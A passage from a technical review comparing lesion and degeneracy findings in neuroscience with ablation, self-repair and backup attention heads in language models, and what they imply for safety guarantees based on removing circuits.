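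These experiments show that a deficit doesn't prove that the silenced area performed the lost function. Silencing Nif impaired the song because it disrupted HVC, which could produce the song without Nif after adjusting. Ablating a component of a neural network could have a similar effect if it gave later layers activations unlike those they received in training.

But a trained model's weights are fixed when it runs, so it doesn't adjust to an ablation over hours or days. Ablation therefore measures only something like the immediate effect of muscimol, not the recovery. If the lost component only kept another part working, further training could bring the behaviour back, as homeostasis did in the finch. So if a developer removed a component that a test had shown to be necessary for an unsafe behaviour, and then fine-tuned the edited model, they would have to test it again.

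### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues describe their results using a distinction from genetics. An area is permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour immediately depends on the area's activity but gets no essential information from it. It is instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. Nif and the motor cortex appear permissive for the skills in these experiments.

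Both areas may be instructive at other times. The motor cortex is essential when a rat first learns the lever task, and Nif helps young finches learn to imitate song. A researcher who lesioned only trained animals would find no deficit and might conclude that neither area was involved in the skill. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* makes a similar point about memory. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, was not necessary for recalling memories, so anyone who relied on them could have overlooked evidence that it was sufficient. When a behaviour survives the loss of an area, the experiment shows only that the area is dispensable under the conditions tested.

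The absence of a deficit can also mean that another area has taken over. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, devised an experiment to separate this possibility from the one that Otchy and colleagues described. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns, then used light to silence the primary visual cortex in three stages:

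- They first silenced it intermittently, which severely impaired detection on the silenced trials.
- They then kept it silent throughout each session for six days. By the first full day, the mice had largely recovered.
- They finally returned to intermittent silencing on a third of trials, and the deficit reappeared on the first day.

If the visual cortex had been merely permissive, the areas that depended on it should have adjusted during the second stage and coped well in the third. Quintana and colleagues considered whether that adjustment might have worn off between sessions, but then the mice would have started each session of continuous silencing badly, and they did not. The better explanation is that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task and can switch to a backup pathway through other circuits when it stays silent.

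The silencing reduced average firing in the visual cortex by only about 76 per cent, so the remaining activity could have contributed to the recovery. But seven mice that had lost the visual cortex to permanent lesions also recovered substantially, though not completely, within about a week. Other circuits can therefore probably do much of the task without the visual cortex.

These results make it hard to decide which kind of removal is more trustworthy. Otchy and colleagues warn that temporary silencing can overstate what an area does. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, cite the same experiments to warn that lesions can understate an area's role because they give the brain days or weeks to compensate. Both warnings are reasonable. An area may be necessary in the minutes after its removal but not a week later, so researchers who call an area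 necessary should specify how long after removal they mean.

### The argument over "necessary and sufficient"

Many neuroscientists summarise experiments like these by calling a group of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. In formal logic, the phrase means two conditions always occur together. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because every square has them and every polygon that has them is a square.

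Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) argue in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary* that biologists use the phrase "necessary and sufficient" without its logical meaning, and that this has led to mistakes. One of their examples is the command neuron, a single cell that can trigger a whole behaviour. Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) reports their complaint that so few cells meet the "necessary and sufficient" standard that researchers have come to doubt whether command neurons exist. The standard excludes the Mauthner cell, for example, which drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians. Yoshihara and Yoshihara would prefer "indispensable and inducing", but they think it would be better still for researchers to spell out the limits of what each experiment suggests instead of relying on a short phrase.

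At the time, Nature counted one use of the new wording, in the paper that proposed it. The wording has since spread at least a little. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, gives "inducing" as an alternative name for sufficiency experiments.

Anderson and Sternberg defend the old phrase "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for the results of two experiments. A gene is "necessary" for a process if disabling it prevents the process, and "sufficient" if increasing its activity causes the process in excess, or at a time or place where it doesn't normally occur. The two words describe results from two differently altered organisms, so they don't have to be logically equivalent. A gene can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse, just as a circuit can pass one test and fail the other.

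They accept that researchers who activate a population of neurons and then inhibit it may be seeing the effects of different cells within it, so the phrase applies to the population and not to every member. They also draw their own distinction between permissive and instructive roles, using the analogy of a car. Petrol is permissive because the car won't move without it but goes no faster on a full tank than on half. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so researchers can't tell the two roles apart by removing a component and have to increase its activity instead. This definition depends on how the output responds to more activity, whereas Otchy and colleagues' depends on whether the component supplies essential information.

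Although they defend the phrase, Anderson and Sternberg state that when a gene is necessary in their sense, the process might still occur without it under other experimental conditions. They therefore reject the reading that a safety guarantee would need.

In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin argues that claims about whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour depend on context, and that researchers can rarely list everything in the context that matters. Calling a circuit sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse means that activating it was enough for the researchers to produce chasing, in a cat that already had working muscles, other circuits and a suitable setting. Calling it necessary means that removing it was enough to stop the chasing on that occasion. Many such claims are also averages over trials and animals, and may not hold for every individual.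 Gomez-Marin concludes that switching a behaviour on and off does not explain it, and that neuroscience needs a stronger theory of behaviour. Even a safety engineer who wanted only control would need it to work in untested contexts, and an explanation is one of the few things that could justify expecting that.

Grace Lindsay's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*, published in The Transmitter, concentrates on sufficiency, which she argues is always conditional. A brainstem structure can't be sufficient for a mouse's cries in the strict sense, because the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Sufficiency also depends on conditions inside the brain. Chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit functions, and researchers who activate one area usually don't know what state they have left the downstream areas in. A slightly different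 experiment might produce a different state and lead another researcher to the opposite conclusion. Lindsay argues that researchers should spend their time working out these conditions.

"Sufficient" also means something different in the two fields. Neuroscientists usually activate an area and leave the rest of the brain running, which is closer to denoising than to the sufficiency test on a circuit. The circuit test is more demanding, but its result is also conditional. The indirect object circuit, for example, needed every MLP layer to keep running.

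### When a lesion can show necessity

The neurobiologist Paul Grobstein reached perhaps the most sceptical conclusion about lesions, that they can prove a circuit is adequate for a behaviour but not that it is necessary. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) discusses his argument that damage to one part of the nervous system can alter a distant part, so that circuitry which could still produce a behaviour fails to do so. If an animal still performs a task after losing an area, whatever remains must be adequate for it. If the animal fails, the lost area may have been doing the task, or its loss may have disabled other circuitry that could do it.

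Applied to neural networks, Grobstein's argument implies that a necessity test gives its firmest result when a harmful behaviour survives the ablation of a circuit, which researchers usually regard as a failure. The behaviour's survival proves that the rest of the network is sufficient to produce it.

Seghier and Price think that Grobstein goes too far as a general rule. They agree with the argument where the effect of a lesion changes over time or with context, or where different people use different sets of regions for the same ability, which is a form of degeneracy. But they think researchers can sometimes infer that a region is necessary, for example when the relation between lesion and symptom does not depend on time or vary between individuals. They still recommend caution, for four reasons:

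- If symptoms last only until the surviving circuits adapt, it is unclear whether the lost region deserves to be called necessary.
- Lasting symptoms tend to follow very large lesions, which makes it difficult to tell which part of the damage matters.
- A region can be necessary for a function even though damage to it is not necessary for the symptom, because damage to any other essential region would cause the same symptom.
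- Finding that some regions are necessary does not show that the others are unnecessary.

They prefer to call a region "critical", which implies only that damage to it will affect processing in a way that might cause symptoms at some point.

A language model with fixed weights avoids some of these difficulties. Its weights do not change after damage as a brain does, so it matters much less when researchers test it. Researchers can run every test on identical copies, which removes the differences found between patients. They can also ablate one component without damaging its neighbours, which a stroke rarely allows. Differences in context remain a difficulty, and a language model's context includes every prompt a user might write.

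## What is degeneracy, and how is it detected in biological systems?

A behaviour can survive damage to a brain, or to any other living system, because something else in the system can also produce it. Biologists call this redundancy if the part that takes over is a copy of the damaged one, as when a person loses one kidney and manages with the other. If the part has a different structure, they call it degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally set out this distinction in 2001 in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, and pointed out that degenerate parts may do the same job in one context and different jobs in another.

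Geneticists encounter degeneracy when they delete a gene (a knockout) and see no visible defect. Mice without the gene for myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, are fertile and exercise normally. They have no spare copy of the gene, but their hearts grow more capillaries and their blood carries more red cells, so oxygen still reaches the muscle. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), a review of how brain imaging developed, gives an evolutionary reason to expect such cases. Natural selection does not remove a mutation that has no visible effect, so a population comes to include individuals that function equally well with different genes.

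Redundancy is easier to find than degeneracy, because a researcher who knows one part can look for others that resemble it. A degenerate pathway may look nothing like the known one, so the researcher has to test what it does. Most of the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small joined heads with the same function, which is close to redundancy.

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020) use the words a little differently in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*. For them, being able to lift a cup with either hand is degeneracy, and using both hands when one would do is redundancy, meaning wasted effort. They measure degeneracy as the entropy, or uncertainty, of beliefs about what caused an outcome. If the left and right hands are equally likely to have lifted the cup, the entropy is 1 bit. If the right hand is 99 per cent likely, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, although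 the left hand may be just as capable. A measure based on likely use gives little weight to a backup that rarely operates, so it would be a poor guide for a safety guarantee.

### Two ways to read a word

Reading aloud is the usual example of degeneracy in neuroscience. A reader can sound a word out, using rules that link letters to sounds, or recognise it as a whole. *Inter-subject variability in the use of two different neuronal networks for reading* (Seghier, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes the evidence from two kinds of dyslexia that follow brain damage. People with surface dyslexia have more trouble with irregular words such as "choir" than with invented ones such as "choop". People with phonological dyslexia have the opposite problem. But both groups read regular words such as "chop" relatively well, which suggests that either method is enough to read them.

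Reading is therefore degenerate for some words and not for others. Someone who can no longer sound words out can still read "chop" by another route, but not "choop", so a test of only regular words would not detect the loss.

### Why there may be no necessary and sufficient area

Price and Friston (2002) argued in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* that, because of degeneracy, lesions cannot identify the brain areas necessary for a task, and scans of people doing the task cannot identify the sufficient ones. Neuroscientists once hoped to combine these two methods to find areas that were both necessary and sufficient, as Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) recount in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*.

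If two systems, X and Y, can each do a task, a patient who loses only one of them performs normally, so neither is necessary. If both are active in a healthy person, a scan can't show whether the person needs both or only one. There may then be no single area that is both necessary and sufficient. Genon and colleagues describe the effect on the field as "a conceptual mourning". But this argument shows only that a second system is possible, so researchers still have to find out whether a particular task has one.

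In *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004), Noppeney, Friston and Price distinguish degeneracy within one brain from degeneracy across people. Within one brain, the systems that can perform a task may be active in parallel, or one may stay latent as a backup. Across people, each person may have only one of the systems, and which one differs between people. A study of many people could therefore find two systems even if no participant could switch to the other system after an injury. Degeneracy within one brain matters more for a safety guarantee, because the guarantee concerns one particular model.

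### Comparing individuals

Imaging studies usually average over participants, which can hide degeneracy. Seghier and Price (2018), in *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*, give the example of summing the numbers from 1 to 8. One person might add them in turn, and another might calculate 8 × 9 / 2. If the two strategies use different brain areas, the average map may omit areas that matter to some people and combine others in a pattern that no individual shows. Seghier and Price therefore recommend treating differences between people as data instead of noise.

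In the 2008 reading study, Seghier and colleagues scanned 54 people aged 13 to 74 while they read familiar object names aloud, and analysed the 43 whose scans were good enough. These readers were 99 per cent accurate, but they relied on different parts of the brain. Some had more activity in the left inferior frontal cortex and the front of the left occipito-temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps process written words. Others had more activity in the back of that region and in the right inferior parietal cortex.

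Fifteen of the adults also read irregular and invented words outside the scanner. The faster they read irregular words relative to invented ones, the more they used the second set of regions. The way people read therefore predicted which regions they used more, though not as one might expect, because earlier studies had associated the back of the occipito-temporal region with invented words.

These people were equally accurate readers, but Seghier and colleagues could not tell whether they were equally fast, because they could not extract response times from the scanner recordings. *The weight of skill*, a study of 33 literate people, found that how much each person relied on one route or the other depended partly on their proficiency with written words. Some of the variation may therefore reflect differences in skill rather than the use of different but equally good systems.

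It is also hard to tell two groups of readers from one group with a wide spread. *Individual Differences in the Neural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Single Word Reading* reports two subgroups among readers who were 98.2 per cent accurate on average. But one of the measures used to choose the number of subgroups, the silhouette score, is undefined for a single group, so it could not be used to test whether one group fitted better than two. Noppeney, Penny and colleagues proposed a more suitable test in *Identification of degenerate neuronal systems based on intersubject variability*. If people use different systems, their brain activity should form several clusters instead of one, and statistical model comparison can assess which of these fits the data better.

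Even clear clusters would not show that any one person has two systems. For example, about 7 per cent of people process language mainly in the right hemisphere, and Seghier and Price attribute this mostly to genes. They expect people to recover quickly from brain damage if healthy people can switch easily between systems, and more slowly if the difference between people is built in. The speed of recovery is therefore some evidence of whether a person had the second system before the damage.

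### Patients with more than one lesion

Damage to both systems provides more direct evidence. The table shows what each kind of damage should do under three hypotheses about how a task depends on X and Y, assuming no third system can perform the task.

| Hypothesis | Loss of X only | Loss of Y only | Loss of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs both X and Y | Deficit | Deficit | Deficit |
| Either X or Y is enough | No deficit | No deficit | Deficit |
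| The task uses neither | No deficit | No deficit | No deficit |

Single lesions can't separate the second hypothesis from the third, so researchers also need patients who have lost both systems. The review *Modules and brain mapping* describes three patients with damage to one or both of two reading pathways. One pathway runs through the left parietal cortex, and the other runs through the left putamen and insula, which lie deeper in the brain. Two patients had damage to only one pathway and could read normally. The third had damage to both and read poorly. The review concludes that either pathway can support reading. But the third patient had also lost more tissue overall, so a fourth patient with an equally large lesion that spared one pathway would make the comparison stronger.

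Such patients are rare. Suppose that strokes damage X in 20 per cent of patients and Y in 20 per cent, independently. If the task needs both systems, 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent of patients will have a deficit. If either system is enough, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent will. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, a practical guide, warns that the method has little power to detect deficits that depend on a combination of lesions. The method also provides no evidence about areas that are never damaged in the patients studied, and it cannot separate the functions of areas that are always damaged together.

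### Alternating lesions and scans

Price and Friston proposed alternating between the two methods. Researchers first look for people who can still do a task after losing a brain area that healthy people use for it, then scan them to see which areas are active instead. Those areas are candidates for a second system. The researchers then look for people who have lost those areas as well. If some of these people can still do the task, another scan may reveal a third system. Conditional co-ablation uses similar reasoning to find components of a neural network that matter more once a known pathway is removed.

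Researchers have used this approach in both directions. *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex* compared connection strengths in a patient's brain with those in healthy readers. It then grouped the healthy readers by the pathways they relied on between visual areas and the areas that control speech. If some healthy people already use the pathway that a patient depends on, the patient's brain probably did not build it after the injury.

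The scans need careful interpretation because a lesion can change activity in distant areas, and may do so only during certain tasks. *Modules and brain mapping* describes a patient with damage to the left putamen. Activity in the patient's precentral cortex, an area involved in articulation, was abnormally low during successful reading but normal during picture naming. An area whose activity changes after a lesion could be compensating for the damage or just receiving different input.

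### Sharing the credit between two systems

Shapley values combine the results of many lesions, and two systems are enough to show how the averaging works. If X and Y can each do a task, let v be 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails:

v(neither) = 0, v(X) = 1, v(Y) = 1, v(X and Y) = 1

Removing X from the intact system changes the score by v(X and Y) − v(Y) = 0, and removing Y also changes it by 0. To calculate the Shapley values, we start with neither system and add them one at a time:

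- If X comes first, X adds 1 and Y then adds 0.
- If Y comes first, Y adds 1 and X then adds 0.

The average is 1/2 for each system. Between them they receive all the credit, which corrects the result from single lesions.

As in the four-component example, the values would be the same if the task needed both systems. An extension of the method can separate the two cases by measuring how X and Y interact:

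interaction = (joint contribution of X and Y) − (contribution of X with Y removed) − (contribution of Y with X removed)

If either system alone is enough, this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and a negative number means their functions overlap. If the task needs both, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, because neither contributes anything without the other.

For larger systems, researchers have to estimate from a sample of the possible orders. Zavaglia and colleagues consider this sampling suitable for networks of up to about 100 elements, fewer than the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

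### A network that played Space Invaders

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by studying an artificial network. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* compared single lesions with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons that had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for humans.

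The experiment followed a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled each transistor of a simulated microprocessor in turn to see which games would still start. Some transistors seemed specific to particular games, but Jonas and Kording called that conclusion "grossly misleading" because transistors only carry out simple functions that many programs share.

In the game-playing network, removing a single neuron usually made little difference to the score. Two input neurons stood out as important, and removing either of two others improved the score. Neuron 0 seemed not to matter at all, since removing it along with all 11 of its connections did no harm. But when the researchers cut connections one at a time, the most damaging cut was to one of those 11, neuron 0's connection to itself.

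Neuron 0 is the output for taking no action. One of the inputs excites it, and its inhibitory connection to itself keeps its activity low. Without that connection, neuron 0 dominates the other outputs and the player freezes. Cutting the input as well restores the score, like the second lesion in the Sprague effect. The network's weights were fixed throughout, so the recovery did not depend on relearning.

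Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, and the researchers concluded that single lesions give biased results. They also found that a second measure, how much a lesion changes the correlations between neurons' activity, could make this bias look like a reliable finding. The single lesions that lowered the score most also tended to change the correlations most, but the correlation changes had no such relation to the Shapley values. The two measures can agree because both depend on the same single lesions.

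The single lesion to neuron 0 was a misleading guide to how the network worked, but it correctly predicted the score after removing only neuron 0. A Shapley value averages over many differently damaged networks, most of which nobody would use, so it is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for checking a final edit.

### Why the list of systems may be incomplete

These methods can show that a second system exists, by Grobstein's argument about tasks that survive a lesion. Showing that X and Y are the only systems is much harder. Even if every known patient who has lost both fails the task, a third system, Z, could still exist if the lesions disrupted it from a distance, if patients needed practice to use it, or if the task did not call for it.

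The last possibility is common in psychology because people can often do a task in several ways. Genon and colleagues give the example of remembering a pair of items. A person can recall the pair as a single unit or recall each item separately, and the second method is more likely to involve the hippocampus. The method participants use therefore partly determines whether a study finds a role for the hippocampus.

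Comparing more people helps, but rare systems are easy to miss. If one reader in a hundred relied on Z, a random sample of 43 would include no such reader about 65 per cent of the time. If Z were latent in everyone, comparing healthy readers would not reveal it, however large the sample. The problem persists in current work. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* proposes using multilayer networks to model relationships between lesions and symptoms that involve many areas at once.

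Dividing the whole system into parts ensures that no region is left out, but it can still miss a pathway. The eight regions per hemisphere that Zavaglia and colleagues used cover the entire brain, but each is large enough to contain several systems, which would be hidden if the region were treated as one part. The game-playing network avoids this problem because its parts are individual neurons. Its 19 neurons form only 524,288 combinations, so a researcher could test all of them and find every set of neurons that is enough to play the game, though only for the situations that arose during the test.

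## Do language models compensate when a component is removed?

When a researcher ablates part of a language model, the output often changes less than that part's contribution would suggest, because later components compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single run, with the weights fixed, so it doesn't involve learning.

### Direct and total effects

Self-repair is possible because every component reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it, so ablating a head changes the inputs and outputs of later components. The head's direct effect is what it adds to a token's logit when every later component is held at its original output. The total effect, which a necessity test measures, also includes the effect of later components responding to the ablation.

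In this invented example, four sources add up to the logit of the correct answer:

| Contribution to the logit | Intact model | Head A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| MLP layer M, later still | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.4 |

If B and M had not responded, the logit would have fallen to 8.0. It falls only to 9.4, because B adds 0.8 more than before and M subtracts 0.6 less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

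self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect) = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

The later components have restored 70 per cent of what A contributed. A researcher who saw only the drop of 0.6 would greatly underestimate A's importance in the intact model.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered this behaviour in 2022 while studying indirect object identification. They knocked out the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated their search for influential heads with those three removed, they found the backup name movers. They also found that the negative name movers now reduced the logit difference by less, and that one of them increased it.

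Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so could encourage it to develop backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

They gave this model 1,209 prompts that required it to recall a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. In their detailed examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these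 two responses together reversed about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

McGrath and colleagues found this surprising because a model never encounters such ablations in normal use, so the ability to compensate seems wasteful. They conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would make backup components useful during training.

### How common and how complete is self-repair?

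Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers at once. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, usually a million tokens. For each head, they examined the 2 per cent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model performed better without the head.

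They identified two mechanisms. The first is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to its overall size, before the model calculates its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too, and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

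Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2 per cent rescaling restores more than a third of the 0.5 lost, without any component acting as a backup. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure imprecise.

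In the second mechanism, which MLP layer M illustrates in the example, some late neurons partly cancel what earlier heads have written, and they cancel less when a head is removed. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In a test on the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. A developer therefore couldn't prevent this kind of compensation by deleting a short, fixed list of neurons.

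Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first to do it may produce a signal that suppresses the others. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head does the task instead. In support of this, the backup name movers began moving names when they were given the residual stream that the main name movers normally take as input. However, the model did not seem to compensate at all for the loss of some basic kinds of head.

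Rushing and Nanda think it is good for circuit discovery that repair is incomplete, because an important head usually still has a noticeable effect when ablated. That is reasonable for deciding which heads belong in a circuit, but less reassuring for a safety guarantee, because repair that averages 70 per cent could be complete on a safety-critical prompt.

### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components responsible for self-repair already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablating the signal's source only releases this opposition. The word "backup" suggests instead that these components are idle until something fails. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two accounts because it removes the signal all at once, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps.

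They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set the strength of these neurons' signal, λ, to values between 1 (its normal level) and −1 (the level for the opposite answer), with 0 meaning no signal either way. They then measured how much each later component r supported the correct answer. The result was close to a straight line:

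E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ_r is a fixed slope. A component that switched on at some threshold would produce a bend rather than a straight line. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these slopes, 52 were negative, so the component opposed the signal more as the signal grew stronger. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at held-out values with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. On the indirect object task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

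This account may not explain every backup head's response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one after another. The opposition from suppressing heads fell almost to zero, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, and the contribution from backup heads grew. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not make those backups contribute more, so their response must also have depended on other changes in the network.

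If most compensating components are already active, researchers have some chance of identifying them before removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of a component's slope from the model's weights. A backup component that has no effect in the intact model would be much harder to find.

### Conditional co-ablation

The proof by Gong and colleagues that such a backup can look just like an irrelevant component uses a very small model. Let q be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they have been removed. Let b be the activation of a backup and n the activation of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1. The contribution to the output is

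q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the backup's activation is multiplied by zero, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly adjusting its activation changes the output. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. When q is 0, the output equals b, so ablating the backup removes the whole contribution, while ablating n still has no effect.

Conditional co-ablation uses this difference to rank components by how much the effect of ablating each one grows once the primary components are removed. Gong and colleagues measure the effect across the model's whole output distribution, so they don't need to know the right answer to each prompt.

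On the indirect object task, with the three name movers as the primary components, the method ranked backups above other heads 94 per cent of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.941, where guessing would give 0.5). The best standard attribution method, which estimates each head's importance from the intact model, averaged 0.665 across the four sets of prompts, although the paper's abstract gives 0.815. Measuring each head's effect only after the removal gave 0.758, lower than the method's 0.941 because heads that had been important all along also ranked highly.

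Two other measurements on the intact model did about as well as conditional co-ablation. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the indirect object's name gave 0.96. The second ranking requires knowing in advance what a name mover does.

Despite its high ROC-AUC, the method included four of the eight documented backups in its top eight heads and about six in its top twenty. A developer who removed the top twenty would have left some known backups in place.

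Gong and colleagues also checked whether any comparable damage would reveal the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of only about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed. LayerNorm could not explain the result either, because holding its scaling factors fixed raised the score to 0.983.

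They also measured how the contributions to the logit difference changed after the removal:

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The documented backups already contributed in the intact model, so they weren't fully dormant. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the backups' output rose in nearly equal steps, which fits the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found. The other 133 heads contributed slightly more to the recovery than the eight backups (1.16 versus 1.11). A list of known backups can therefore leave out about half of the compensation.

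Gong and colleagues tested whether the heads they had found were responsible for some of the repair. They removed the name movers and froze selected heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57 when they froze the documented backups, 0.90 when they froze the eight heads the method ranked highest, and 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

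Adding the top eight heads to the circuit also made it more complete. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, then compared how far the logit difference fell in each. Adding the heads reduced the gap between the two drops from 0.47 to 0.24, although the abstract reports a change from 0.75 to 0.21. Adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave an even smaller gap, 0.18, but the top eight in that ranking included just one documented backup. A circuit can therefore respond more like the full model without containing most of the known backups.

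The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on their ability to continue repeated sequences. They removed the four heads most involved in this, then ten more that the method selected. In all eight models, removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads. But in three of the eight, removing the heads with the largest individual effects in the intact model did more damage than removing the method's selections, and the best method based on the intact model did slightly more damage on average. Nobody has documented backup heads in these models, so nobody can check directly how many the method missed.

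In a separate test on four kinds of attention head in GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head actually did. The method is therefore a good way to look for backups, but a low score is poor evidence that a component is not a backup.

### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup and found none. They studied how models distinguish people from inanimate things when completing a sentence. For example, a word like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a word like "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, they found circuits that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

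Punzo and colleagues found that ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. They also ablated many other sets of 20 highly ranked connections, and even the most damaging set left faithfulness at 0.58 or more. They then removed the entire circuit and ran the same discovery method on the rest of the network. The best circuit they found had a faithfulness below 0.0005 in every model. When they removed only the top 20 connections and searched again, the best circuit had a faithfulness of 0.056.

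This is good evidence against a strong, compact backup for this task. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could still appear with a different measure of success or different sentences, or could involve many more connections. They also kept only the sentence pairs that each model handled correctly, about half of the total.

The location of the removed connections may help explain the contrast with GPT-2 small's name movers. One of the most important connections in the animacy circuits carried information from the input to the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Removing this connection may deprive every later component, including any backup, of that information. The name movers come near the end of their circuit, so when they are removed, other heads can still use the output of the earlier steps. If this explanation is right, a developer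 who wants to remove a behaviour should look for an early component that all its pathways share, because that component alone would be a blocking set.

But even a thorough search on one kind of sentence may miss components that a model uses on others. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the type of word expected, the original circuits gave the right kind of answer 5 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 84 to 94 per cent for the full models. The models must therefore have relied on components outside the circuits.

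### Self-repair and recovery in brains

Self-repair differs from most recovery after brain damage in its speed and cause. The zebra finches that lost Nif took hours or days to regain their normal songs, whereas a language model compensates on the first prompt after an ablation, before it produces any tokens. As long as the weights stay fixed, one run therefore shows all the compensation that will occur on that prompt. If the researcher restores the component, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

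### When backups matter for safety

Backups are a direct threat to a guarantee that depends on removing a circuit. They also distort necessity tests, as Gong and colleagues found when they ablated the name movers and their backups separately and together. Dividing each fall by the original logit difference of 2.57 gives the necessity scores:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference | Necessity score |
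|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All eleven | 1.30 | 0.51 |

A researcher who tested each group alone would conclude that neither mattered much. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) found the same pattern in its group ablations. Even with all eleven heads removed, GPT-2 small kept about half of its logit difference and answered 71 per cent of prompts correctly. If this had been an unsafe behaviour, removing the main circuit and every documented backup would have left it in place on most prompts.

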